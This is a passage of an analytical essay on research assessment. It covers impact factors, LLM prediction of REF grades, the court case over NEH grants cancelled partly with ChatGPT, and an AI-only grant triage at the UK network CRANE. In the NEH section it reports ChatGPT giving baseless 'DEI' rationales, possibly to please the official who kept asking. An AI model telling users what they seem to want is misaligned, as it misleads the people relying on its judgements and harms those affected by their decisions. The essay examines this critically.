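Clarivate had a fair point about the 7 percent. Most people take a listing to mean that an editor accepted the paper, and they may never open eLife's assessment. Clarivate's case is weaker for the other 93 percent. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *eLife won’t get an impact factor, says Clarivate* (2024), the company said that these papers had been "validated by peer review" and met its 24 quality criteria. One could defend the rule by arguing that leaving out a journal's weakest papers would inflate its average, but an author whose evidence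 reviewers had called "compelling" still lost the impact factor because of what reviewers wrote about other people's papers.

eLife replied that it had "never wanted" an impact factor, which says little about any individual article. It accepted partial indexing and kept its model. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop, who blogs as deevybee, thought in *I don't care about journal impact factors* (2024) that the discussion had missed the graver consequence for authors, which was the loss of visibility when an index leaves their work out.

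Clarivate explained its decision publicly, which is more than many authors get from an anonymous referee. But eLife had to take its objections to the same company that had made the decision, and individual authors had no part in the argument.

### Three attempts at a remedy

Researchers had been trying to reduce reliance on such numbers for over a decade. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which a group of editors and publishers drew up in 2012, calls on institutions not to use journal-based measures as a substitute for judging individual articles, or in hiring, promotion and funding decisions. More than 20,000 people and organisations have signed it.

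Signing DORA is easy, and it is hard to know how much committees have changed. McKiernan and colleagues examined documents from several years after DORA, and no institution in their sample prohibited the impact factor. In May 2025 eLife reported that more than 100 institutions and funders, over 95 percent of those that responded to its enquiries, still considered its papers in evaluations. That is encouraging, but institutions that had stopped counting eLife papers had less reason to reply, and a policy office cannot know what a committee member thinks when a journal has no impact factor.

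The Leiden Manifesto, which five specialists in research measurement published in *Nature* in 2015, sets out ten principles for using indicators well. (It is unrelated to the more recent Leiden Declaration on AI in mathematics.) One principle is that the people under evaluation should be able to verify the data and the analysis. A researcher could then find, say, that a database had credited three of their papers to a namesake, and have the record corrected before a committee met. But a researcher whose university does not subscribe to the database cannot make even this basic check.

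The Barcelona Declaration on Open Research Information (2024) tries to remove this obstacle. Its signatories, more than a hundred universities, funders and other organisations, commit to making openness the norm for the information they use to assess research. Some institutions have acted on the same idea by leaving Clarivate. Sorbonne University ended its Web of Science subscription in 2024, and the CNRS, France's national research agency, followed in 2026. Losing customers is a real consequence for the company, but it does not help an author whom a committee has already turned down.

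### Predicting the grades of British research

Britain's Research Excellence Framework (REF) has long avoided journal rankings. Expert panels award up to four stars to the work universities submit, and the results guide about £2 billion of public funding a year. In the last exercise, in 2021, no panel could use impact factors, though some could consult citation counts for individual papers.

Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* (2025) puts the cost of the 2021 REF at £471 million, so predicting the panels' grades instead has an obvious appeal. Citations alone are not enough to do this. The review *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) found many studies in which citation measures correlated with departments' grades, but none with a method that could closely predict the average scores.

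The information scientist Mike Thelwall and colleagues tried combining many indicators in *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* (2022). They had confidential access to the 2021 panels' provisional scores for about 85,000 articles. In each field they trained machine learning programs on half the articles, using details such as citation counts, and had the programs grade the rest. *Predicting article quality scores with machine learning* (2023), by the same team, reports that the programs got 72 percent of grades right at best. In much of the social sciences, arts and humanities, the programs did little better than always guessing the most common grade.

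Such errors would hurt a large department less than the figure suggests, because the REF publishes only the share of a department's work at each level, so a paper graded too high can cancel out one graded too low. A department with 20 papers could not rely on its errors cancelling out.

ChatGPT needs no training on the panels' scores. For *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, Thelwall and Yaghi (2024) gave it the titles and abstracts of up to 200 articles in each of the REF's 34 fields, half from the highest-scoring departments and half from the lowest. The panels' scores for single articles are secret, so Thelwall and Yaghi compared ChatGPT's scores with departmental averages. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the articles in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two sets of scores were unrelated. The correlation was 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and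 neuroscience but only 0.08 in philosophy. In clinical medicine it was slightly negative, at −0.12, which *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* (2024) suggests may be due to which departments happened to be in the sample.

These results are hard to judge. Comparing the best departments with the worst is easier than grading a typical set of papers. But a departmental average is a rough proxy for an article's own grade, which would tend to hide agreement. The departments' results were also public, so the model may have recognised work from a famous department.

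*Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's scores agree better with expert judgement when it is given only the title and abstract than when it is given the full text. This should worry anyone who wants to use the scores as verdicts, because a referee who did better without the methods section would not be checking the methods. These models are now old, and their successors may well read more carefully, but a good correlation with expert judgement would not by itself show that they do.

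### What outsiders can check

Clarivate publishes the formula for the impact factor, so an author can work out in advance what a retraction will do to a journal's figure. Clarivate also announces any rule changes. A ChatGPT score has no such formula, and the same request can produce different scores, which is why Thelwall and Yaghi averaged 30 scores for each article.

Still, the LLM works from the article's abstract, whereas the impact factor contains no information about the article. Some LLMs are also easier to check than others. The 2025 study tested Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google that can run on a university's computers, and found correlations about 84 percent as strong as those of the larger GPT-4o. If a university used such a model and published its instructions, authors could rerun the scoring without a subscription, though they would not learn why a paper got two stars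 rather than three. This arrangement would still come closer to the Leiden Manifesto's demand than the impact factor does.

### AI in the next REF

The University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector* describes how some of the 16 institutions in the REF-AI study were already using generative AI to assess the quality of their own research, and some had built tools for the purpose. The University of Bristol led the study and Research England funded it. Liam Earney of Jisc, the universities' technology body, co-authored the study and wrote in *Generative AI and the REF* that most of this activity was "happening quietly in the background". In the study's survey of almost 400 staff, most academics opposed using AI to assess the REF.

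The study recommended human verification to confirm that final judgements rest on academic expertise. Wonkhe's *Before we automate REF there are three issues* objects that people who only check a machine's assessments may gradually lose the expertise to do so. *Pause for REFlection*, from the higher education think tank HEPI, adds that universities should not hand the work entirely to one of a few dominant technology companies.

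The final rules for REF 2029, published on 11 November 2026, bar panellists from uploading content to an AI tool or using AI to generate judgements on quality, according to Salmon's *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?* (2026). Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026) reports that Catriona Firth of Research England, which manages the exercise, told a conference that the REF was "not the place to experiment". At the same conference, Richard Watermeyer of Bristol and James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute doubted that the ban could last. A separate British funding call has already let AI alone reject grant applications.

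Roberts's *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (2026) notes that AI is still allowed in the REF's internal administration. Administration can be hard to separate from judgement. In summer 2026, the REF team surveyed universities about its draft policies. REF 2029's *Research Excellence Framework 2029 survey on final policy developments* (2026) said that Microsoft Copilot might help to summarise the responses but was "not used to make decisions". It also said that decisions would draw on a summary of the responses rather than the individual ones. If Copilot had left an objection out of that summary, decision-makers might never have known about it.

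A ban on panellists also does not protect a paper that a university leaves out of its submission because an AI tool scored it badly, since the panel never sees it. The author then depends on the university's own policy. The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* reserves all decisions on quality and selection for its REF groups and rules out using AI to make them. LSE's *Use of AI in REF preparations* requires substantive human checking and asks staff to record which tools and prompts they used, for what purpose, and how they checked the output. An author could at least use that record to find out whether a model played a part in the decision and what staff had asked it.

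## ChatGPT and the cancelled humanities grants

Saved prompts and outputs helped decide a US lawsuit over research funding. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. Two officials from outside the agency had drawn up the cancellation lists, partly with ChatGPT. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven individual grantees sued. On 7 May 2026 the federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, which describes in detail how the officials had used ChatGPT.

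### How the agency had chosen the grants

Congress created NEH in 1965 to support the humanities. An application normally goes first to a panel of peer reviewers, and staff then make a recommendation. It then goes to the National Council on the Humanities, whose 26 private members the President appoints for their expertise in the humanities or commitment to them. The chairperson normally has to wait for the Council's recommendation before deciding, except on small grants. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that chairs had accepted these recommendations more than 90 percent of the time because they trusted the peer review behind them.

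NEH almost never cancelled a grant after awarding it. Wolfson could remember only a couple of cancellations in his about two decades at the agency, and those he could describe involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grant. So the 1,400 grantees had already received a favourable scholarly judgement from several groups of people who could have explained it.

### From staff ratings to ChatGPT

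In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". NEH staff rated each grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection to these subjects.

On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) met the leaders of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). Trump had set up DOGE in the Executive Office of the President to cut spending. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had administered grants or reviewed a humanities project. Fox had already searched the descriptions of NEH grants for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay", which he listed as "Detection Codes". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants", which included one for a book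 about HIV/AIDS activism in American prisons, and "Other Bad Grants".

The next day Wolfson sent them the staff ratings. Fox marked all the grants that staff had flagged as involving DEI, according to the list of court exhibits published by one of the plaintiffs, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026). That left the grants rated "N/A", in which staff had found no connection to DEI. Fox testified that he wanted to find more grants to put on "the road to termination", and he used ChatGPT to look for them.

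Fox took each project's short description from the spreadsheet and asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be factual, begin with "Yes" or "No", and include a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters, or about twenty words. The exhibit contains 1,162 descriptions that he submitted this way. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh opened any of the applications or read the NEH reviewers' comments on them. Cavanaugh thought the spreadsheet descriptions were thorough enough.

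The words "at all" meant that almost any connection to diversity would count. Most work in the humanities concerns a group of people and their culture, so a determined reader can connect nearly all of it to diversity. Fox also never asked about a project's purpose, method or scholarly value. Peer reviewers had judged whether the work was worth funding, and the new process overrode them without anyone being asked that question again.

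### Moses and the plastics industry

One description concerned ancient writings attributed to Moses but not part of the Hebrew Bible, such as the Book of Jubilees and the Testament of Moses. They survive only in damaged fragments. The researchers planned to photograph these under different wavelengths of light to recover and reconstruct the lost text. A specialist would want to know whether the technique could work on manuscripts in that condition and how much new text it might yield. ChatGPT gave a one-sentence answer classifying the project as DEI because it would provide insight into Jewish thought.

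The question was whether the project related to DEI at all, and Jews are a minority, so that answer at least has a traceable connection to the question. The second example lacks even that. "How the City Became Plastic" was a history of how the plastics industry persuaded or pressured American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste programmes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered that it did relate to DEI, explained that the industry had influenced officials to favour plastics, which affected waste management and infrastructure codes, and added the tag "#DEI".

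This explanation summarises the project without mentioning diversity, equity or inclusion. It also breaks two of Fox's instructions by running to nearly 180 characters and by using the phrase "this description", which the full version of the prompt published by ACLS prohibits. Anyone who read it with moderate care would have seen that something had gone wrong.

A reader could have rejected such an answer without understanding how a neural network works, because the model's stated reason was on the spreadsheet in plain English and did not justify the answer. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully checked whether any of the rationales made sense. The government could not point to one case in which Fox had disagreed with a "Yes" and spared the grant.

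### Did they delegate the decision?

Much of the evidence suggests that Fox and Cavanaugh had largely settled the outcome before they had ChatGPT's answers, although at first the case looks like extreme delegation, with officials carrying out a commercial model's verdict.

On the day of their first meeting with NEH, Cavanaugh sent the agency a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants". It listed 1,295 awards from the previous administration, with about $322 million unspent that the government could "presumably" claw back. Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, testified that the aim was to start with as clean a slate as possible. Fox said he had used ChatGPT to "highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, wording that suggests he wanted an argument for one side.

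Fox and Cavanaugh listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40, so they marked roughly 97 percent of the grants they sorted for cancellation. McMahon counts 1,057 that they cancelled because they had labelled them as DEI. They cancelled the other 400 or so without that label. Cavanaugh confirmed that nothing related to DEI could stay on the "keep" list, so a "Yes" from ChatGPT meant a grant would be cancelled, but a grant without a "Yes" could be cancelled too. Most of the grants they spared were archival projects, such as editions of the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

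McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but the wording of the question seems enough to explain most of the answers, and the model sometimes answered "No".

Fox, then, mostly delegated the writing of reasons. This failure differs from that of a reviewer who pastes in an AI report because they have no opinion. Fox and Cavanaugh thought these grants did not fit the new administration's priorities. ChatGPT gave them a separate sentence for each grant, which made a blanket decision look like more than a thousand individual ones. Fox did defend several of those sentences under oath, but that was ten months later, in response to a lawyer's questions.

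The model still mattered, because without it the two men would have had to read more than a thousand descriptions and write something about each, or admit that they had no particular objection to most of them. Either would have slowed them down, and Cavanaugh testified that speed was the aim.

### The chairman's signature

McDonald received the spreadsheet with a column of "DEI Rationales", but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written them. He later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for the job. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project when the rationale made clear it had no DEI component. He conceded in the same email that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice.

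DOGE staff then drafted the letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from an address outside the agency. The version dated 1 April said that the recipient's grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that it materially failed to comply with its terms. It did not mention DEI, keywords or ChatGPT. It invited grantees to contact McDonald with "only urgent questions", though he could not have explained why their grant was cancelled.

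In his deposition, McDonald claimed that he had made the final decisions after all. McMahon did not believe him, partly because McDonald could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. He nearly fits Elish's "moral crumple zone", the person who takes the blame for a system they did not control. But he had agreed to the use of his name, and the court did not accept that the decisions were his.

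### The government's "chosen instrument"

The government's lawyers maintained that McDonald had made the decisions. They also argued, in McMahon's summary, that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing rather than the government's. The passage McMahon quotes from their brief is milder, describing ChatGPT as something Fox used only to bring out the context of a grant and inform the rationale. Under the two arguments together, McDonald, who signed, is responsible for the decisions and ChatGPT for the classifications, which leaves very little responsibility with the two people who made the lists.

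McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. McMahon compared the government with lawyers who file briefs containing citations invented by an AI system. Those lawyers could also blame the AI, but judges sanction them anyway, and most of the lawyers accept the punishment. McMahon added that the government could not treat AI output as the act of "some independent, intervening actor".

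This is a legal answer to the philosophers' worry about a responsibility gap. McMahon did not have to decide what ChatGPT understood or whether anyone could have predicted its answers, because it was enough that officials had adopted them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was not a defendant. That seems right in this case, because a better model would still have received a bad question, and its answers would still have gone unchecked.

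As a moral principle, this applies equally to a programme chair who lets a model reject papers. It is less clear that a court would enforce it against a conference or journal, because the grantees won on grounds specific to government.

### Why the cancellations were unlawful

McMahon gave three grounds. The first was that DOGE had no authority over NEH's grants, because Congress had given that authority to the agency's chairperson. The government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was "purely advisory", yet Fox and Cavanaugh overruled the acting chairman. This ground has little to do with AI, and the cancellations would have failed on it even if the two men had consulted distinguished historians.

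The second ground was the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government may decline to pay for speech, and its lawyers cited Supreme Court decisions that allowed Congress to withhold money from lobbying and from family-planning programmes that included abortion. McMahon replied that Congress had written those limits itself, whereas it had told NEH to support work that reflects the diversity of American culture and to pay particular regard to scholars from underrepresented groups. Once the government has set up a programme to support private expression, officials may not withdraw a grant because they dislike the viewpoint they see in it. McMahon also found that officials had unlawfully penalised grantees for their perceived association with the Biden administration.

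Finally, the cancellations violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because Fox and Cavanaugh had chosen which grants to cancel by race, ethnicity, religion, sex and other protected traits. Fox's keyword list is strong evidence of this. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, notes in its case summary *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* that he ran no similar searches for "white" or "heterosexual".

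One project planned public discussions about Chinese American veterans. ChatGPT answered "Yes", on the grounds that the project would recognise their contributions. Another project offered literature about war to veterans and active members of the military and, in separate forums, to the West Texas community. ChatGPT answered "No" because that project was about veterans. Fox testified that he had done nothing to stop ChatGPT from discriminating by race in how it interpreted DEI.

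The plaintiffs had also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary because nobody had considered the grants individually. This claim was the closest to a rejected author's usual complaint, but McMahon did not decide it. Recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had left it unclear whether a district court could hear such claims about grants, and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds. McMahon also said that it did not matter whether the DEI labels were correct, because officials had acted on them.

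So the ruling does not establish that carelessness alone makes an AI verdict unlawful. Suppose the chairperson, who has the legal authority, had asked ChatGPT whether each project was "original" and cancelled those that got a "No". The judgements might have been just as bad, but none of the three grounds would obviously apply.

### What the grantees won

McMahon declared the cancellations void and ordered the government to withdraw the letters. The government may not cancel the same grants again on the same or similar grounds, or use the cancellations as a basis for spending the money on something else. It must also notify every affected grantee in writing. Because McMahon certified the case as a class action, the order covers grantees who never sued.

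The ruling does not require the government to pay anyone. A claim for money owed under a federal grant may have to go to a different court, the Court of Federal Claims, which cannot strike down an unconstitutional decision. Grantees may therefore win one lawsuit and still need a second to recover their money. Guillén (2026), in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*, reports a similar case in which an appeals court ruled against a freeze affecting the Environmental Protection Agency and other bodies, but held that courts could not force the agencies to pay out.

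For some projects the ruling also came too late. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor of English, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft and the international antiquities trade. According to the complaint, NEH required Kadetsky to take a year's leave from the university. The grant was to run from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, and McMahon ruled one week after it would have ended. A preliminary order in July 2025 had stopped the government from spending the grantees' money elsewhere in the meantime, but it could not restore lost writing time.

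Fox and Cavanaugh faced no personal penalty either, because the plaintiffs had sued them only in their official capacities. They did face some publicity when the associations put videos of the depositions online. Law360's *American Council of Learned Societies et al v. McDonald et al* records a March 2026 ruling that the associations could repost the videos because the witnesses were public officials acting in that role. Bovens would count damage to a reputation as an informal consequence, though it does not help grantees financially.

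The case is now before the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center, the judges are considering whether the cancellations violated equal protection. If they disagree with McMahon on that point, the findings on free speech and DOGE's lack of authority could still support the result. The scholarly associations also have an earlier appeal, from August 2025, over McMahon's dismissal of their claims about the wider dismantling of NEH. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* notes that the Second Circuit refused to expedite that appeal.

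The Supreme Court has not settled the matter either. In November 2026 it declined to hear a related dispute over grants to University of California researchers, which sets no precedent for other cases (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*).

### How anyone found out

When the grantees sued in May 2025, they had learned almost nothing from the letters about how officials had chosen their grants for cancellation. They learned more through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can make the other hand over relevant evidence.

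The government first produced 27 documents, all from NEH, and presented them as the complete record. None showed who had selected the grants or by what criteria, and none mentioned keyword searches or AI. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to supplement it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. Lawyers questioned Cavanaugh, Fox, Wolfson and McDonald under oath in late January 2026, according to the American Historical Association, another of the plaintiffs.

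The new evidence changed the result on one of the main claims. In July 2025 McMahon found that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to succeed in arguing that DOGE lacked authority for what it did. Ten months later, with the emails and depositions available, they won on that argument.

Fox's spreadsheets mattered just as much. They preserved the descriptions he had submitted alongside ChatGPT's answers, so the plaintiffs could compare the two line by line. He had kept them as working files, not as an audit trail, and it was partly luck that they survived in such a useful form. If he had kept only a final list of grants to cancel, the court would have had to rely on his memory of ChatGPT's output about plastics.

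Some evidence was lost because officials had used the messaging app Signal, and messages from the period were automatically deleted. The plaintiffs asked for sanctions, but McMahon refused, finding no proof that anyone had meant to withhold the messages and no harm to the plaintiffs' case, which they had won without them. The loss might have harmed plaintiffs who had less other evidence.

A rejected author or applicant usually has none of these tools. The first obstacle is finding a legal claim. NEH's grantees had already received their awards and were suing a government bound by the Constitution. A private journal owes authors no duty under the First Amendment, and few people have a right to a grant they never received. Data-protection law in some countries may help with automated decisions, but it offers far less than a full American lawsuit.

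Without a lawsuit there is no discovery and there are no depositions, so an author sees only what the editor chooses to send. An author can ask whether a reviewer used ChatGPT, but the editor doesn't have to find out, and the reviewer doesn't have to answer under oath. Saved records are the most likely of the three to exist, since a conference that runs its own system can easily store every prompt and output, but the author has no way to obtain them. A reviewer who secretly uses a personal account may leave no record that the organisers can reach.

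The grantees also benefited from their numbers. More than 1,400 people lost their grants within three days, so they knew that something unusual had happened and could share the cost of finding out what. An author who receives a single rejection has no such warning. The answer about the Chinese American veterans looks much worse beside the one about West Texas, but neither applicant would normally see the other's.

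## Grant applications rejected by AI alone in a British funding call

In the summer of 2026 a British research network used AI to reject half the applications to one of its funding calls before any human had read them. Times Higher Education broke the news on 25 September in *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026), and by 5 October the network had promised to reassess every application. The network had warned applicants that it might use AI and had a panel of academics to make the final choice, whereas the officials who cancelled the NEH grants had not told the agency's chairman about ChatGPT.

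### CRANE and its call

CRANE, the Cyber Security Research and Networking Environment, is a network of academics who work on computer security. According to ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity*, Oxford University's computer science department leads it, with £6 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). EPSRC is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees government funding of academic research. CRANE passes some of its money on to members as small grants.

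On 15 June, CRANE (2026) published a call for pilot projects. It had about £580,000 to award and a limit of £50,000 per project, enough for 11 projects at the maximum. Applicants could write up to 4,000 words and had to submit by 31 July. They could expect an answer by 11 September, which gave CRANE six weeks, mostly in August, to collect reviews from its members and hold a panel meeting.

Funders elsewhere are struggling with the number of applications they receive. RoRI's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding* reports that applications to 12 funders around the world rose by 57 percent between ChatGPT's launch in 2022 and late 2025. A small network with volunteer reviewers has few ways to cope with such an increase.

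CRANE told applicants that it might use AI tools in the "initial assessment" of proposals. It added that "reviewers will be accountable within CRANE for their reviews" and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. These statements did not quite promise that a person would read every proposal, though most applicants would probably have understood them that way. If AI rejects an application at the first stage, no reviewer is ever assigned who could be accountable for it, and the panel never ranks it. CRANE could therefore keep both promises as worded even if nobody there could tell half the applicants what was wrong with their work.

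At an online briefing the same month, CRANE (2026) told potential applicants that any use of AI in evaluation would be "subject to institutional limitations". The slides do not specify these limitations.

The applicants were unusually well qualified to spot the problem, because one theme of the call invited research on avoiding "automation bias" (accepting a machine's output without checking it) and on keeping "meaningful human control" when people work with AI.

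### What the call documents left out

The call document and briefing slides do not name the AI system, its provider or its version. They also omit its instructions and the cut-off for rejection, describe no trial on earlier proposals, and offer no appeal. An applicant who read everything CRANE published before the deadline could not have worked out how the first assessment would go.

The instructions matter most, because "initial assessment" could cover very different tasks. In *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding*, Almeida (2026) separates checks of formal eligibility, such as deadlines and missing forms, from judgements of merit. CRANE had seven criteria, including novelty, value for money and the importance of the security threat. Rejecting a proposal for lack of novelty is a referee's judgement, unlike rejecting one for exceeding the word limit, which is clerical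 work. Almeida also distinguishes AI that informs a decision from AI that determines it, as CRANE's system did for the rejected half of the proposals.

The choice of system also affects confidentiality. CRANE promised to share proposals only with its management team and peer reviewers. Running a model on the network's own computers could be consistent with that promise, but sending proposals to a company's servers would be much harder to justify. Cybersecurity proposals may describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet.

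CRANE committed to keeping a record of its decision-making until 2030. If the record includes the instructions, the model version and the full outputs, someone could use it to re-examine each rejection. A spreadsheet of scores would be much less useful for that purpose.

### The promise to start again

Academics reacted with dismay, and some criticised UKRI because it funds the network. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE would review all the applications again, including those the AI had not rejected.

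That was the right scope, because a panel ranks proposals against one another and restoring the missing half can change everyone's position. But it was hard on applicants who had done well the first time. Projects were due to start between October and December and finish by June 2027, so a researcher who had hoped to hire an assistant in October had to wait, and would have less time for the work unless CRANE moved the end date.

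CRANE already had a steering group that could have asked questions before the press did. Its briefing describes the group as independent, chaired by the chief scientific adviser at the government's science department, and including an EPSRC portfolio manager. The group is close to what Bovens means by a forum, and it is the obvious place to ask who approved the triage and on what evidence.

The second review could also produce useful evidence. If reviewers don't know which applications the AI rejected, CRANE can count how many of the eventual winners were among them. On 3 December CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page still listed the call only as closed.

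### UKRI's own reforms

On 10 September, the day before CRANE had planned to send out its results, UKRI announced eight changes to how it assesses grants. It wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. Salmon (2026), in *The challenges of grant assessment reform*, calls this arguably the year's most consequential development in UK research. UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, promised to keep "expert human judgement at the heart of every decision".

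UKRI plans to test an initial triage in which its own staff can reject applications. It will explore AI assessment separately, starting with a trial on past applications. A model will assess them, and UKRI will compare its conclusions with the decisions people made, so no applicant will lose a grant if the model does badly.

CRANE, a network funded by one part of UKRI, used AI triage on real applicants while another part was still paying to find out whether it worked. UKRI's research unit had already given £106,078 to a team that would test AI on old applications, with triage as one of four possible roles, according to The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*.

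Distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals, can also save time without AI, and UKRI plans to use it more. A pilot cut the time from deadline to decision by 53 to 65 percent, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. Applicants have a reason to mark down their rivals, but every verdict comes from someone who has read the proposal. CRANE's applicants all worked in or near cybersecurity, so they should have been reasonable judges of one another's ideas.

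It is less clear whether UKRI's rules apply to CRANE. UKRI bars its own reviewers from using generative AI, and its *Use of generative AI in application preparation and assessment* sets out responsibilities for applicants, assessors and UKRI as a funder. CRANE holds a UKRI grant and awards grants to others, so it does not clearly belong to any of these groups. UKRI could remove the doubt by including its assessment rules in the terms of every grant that lets the holder fund other people.

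The La Caixa Foundation, a Spanish funder, has tried a more cautious form of triage. According to Science|Business, it used a specially trained model to screen out about one in six applications to a biomedical call, and two human reviewers checked whether each rejection was fair. This takes more work than CRANE's method, but a rejected applicant can ask the two reviewers for their reasons.

### A test on 2,267 applications

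The UKRI-funded project produced its first large test in September 2026. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had AI score 2,267 applications from four British calls held in 2023, two from EPSRC and two from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). Studies like this are rare because funders usually keep unsuccessful proposals and reviewers' scores confidential.

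UKRI let the team use the applications only inside a secure system with no internet connection. This ruled out commercial services such as ChatGPT, so the team used six open-weight models: four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, plus DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3. All six are small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and well behind the best models available in late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what a leading commercial model could do.

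The team gave each model the funder's published criteria and asked for scores on the funder's scale of 1 to 6. They varied the wording of the request and averaged up to ten scores for each proposal. The models received only two sections of each application, on the project's vision and its approach. They did not receive the budget or the account of the applicants' experience, although the instructions still included questions about both.

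The best model, Gemma 3 27B, had an average rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' mean scores, where 1 would mean an identical order. Thelwall and colleagues calculate that, if the reviewers' average is right, the model would pick the better of two proposals between 57 and 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

Human reviewers do not agree with each other much either. The correlation between two individual reviewers averaged 0.24. The model's correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, so it agreed with them somewhat less than a human colleague did. Its correlation with the average of several reviewers was 0.26, but that figure is not comparable with the 0.24 because an average is less erratic than any one reviewer and therefore easier to match.

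The model's scores matched those of the funding panels even less well. The panels assess only the applications that reviewers rate highly. The model's correlation was 0.17 with the panellists' average scores and 0.14 with individual panellists' scores, while the panellists correlated with one another at 0.38. That 0.38 probably overstates how much they would agree independently, because they had all read the same reviews before scoring. Even so, in one ESRC call the model's correlation with two of the three sets of panellists' scores was almost exactly zero, and using it there would be hard to defend.

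The model's scores were also closer together than the reviewers', typically varying by about 0.3 points around the mean, compared with more than 0.8 for reviewers. Each proposal's score was an average of ten whole numbers, so it could only move in steps of 0.1, and roughly one proposal in eight would share the middle score exactly. A funder that wanted to reject exactly half would need another way to separate these proposals.

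Running a second model as a check might not help much. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, tested several models on 142 Swedish medical applications from 1994. The models' overall scores correlated at 0.34 with one another but only 0.22 with the reviewers' scores. If two models agree that a proposal is weak, they may just share the same biases.

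### What rejecting half would cost

Applicants with the best proposals have the most to lose when AI alone rejects applications. Human reviewers can still reject a weak proposal that the model passes, but nobody gets a chance to reinstate a strong one that it removes.

The likely damage follows from the correlation. Suppose that merit and the model's scores both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that their correlation is *ρ*. If a proposal's merit is *y* standard deviations above the mean, the probability that the model puts it in the lower half is:

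**P(rejected) = Φ(−ρy ÷ √(1 − ρ²))**

Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point. The best tenth of proposals begins about 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and half of that tenth lies above 1.64. With *ρ* at 0.26, a proposal at 1.64 has about a 33 percent chance of rejection. The average chance across the best tenth is 32 percent.

In a call with 100 applications, the model would do clearly better than a lottery, which would remove five of the best ten. But it would still remove about three of those ten before anyone had read them.

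This may be too harsh on the model, because it treats the reviewers' average as if it were true merit. Suppose instead that merit is whatever reviewers agree on, and that their errors are independent. Two reviewers whose scores correlate at 0.24 would then each correlate with merit at √0.24, or about 0.49. Dividing the model's 0.19 by 0.49 gives it a correlation with merit of about 0.38. The same formula then gives these results:

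| How the funder picks the half to reject | Correlation with merit | Share of the best tenth lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0 | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B, taking reviewers' average as merit | 0.26 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B, allowing for reviewers' errors | 0.38 | 24% |
| One human reviewer | 0.49 | 17% |
| Average of three human reviewers | 0.70 | 5% |

The lower rows are generous to human reviewers because they count any bias the reviewers share, such as favouring famous universities, as merit. Even so, the table suggests that one hurried reader per proposal would screen proposals better than this model, and that much of the strength of ordinary review comes from asking several people. A newer model might well do better than a single reviewer, but to show this a funder would need to test it on past applications, as UKRI intends to do.

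The share of applications rejected also matters. If the model removed only the lowest sixth, as at La Caixa, it would reject about 7 percent of the best tenth even at the harsher figure of 0.26, and human checkers could recover some of those. Thelwall and colleagues suggest using AI to help identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection, which would be a much smaller group than half of all applications.

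None of this measures the accuracy of CRANE's own system, which may have been much better or worse than Gemma.

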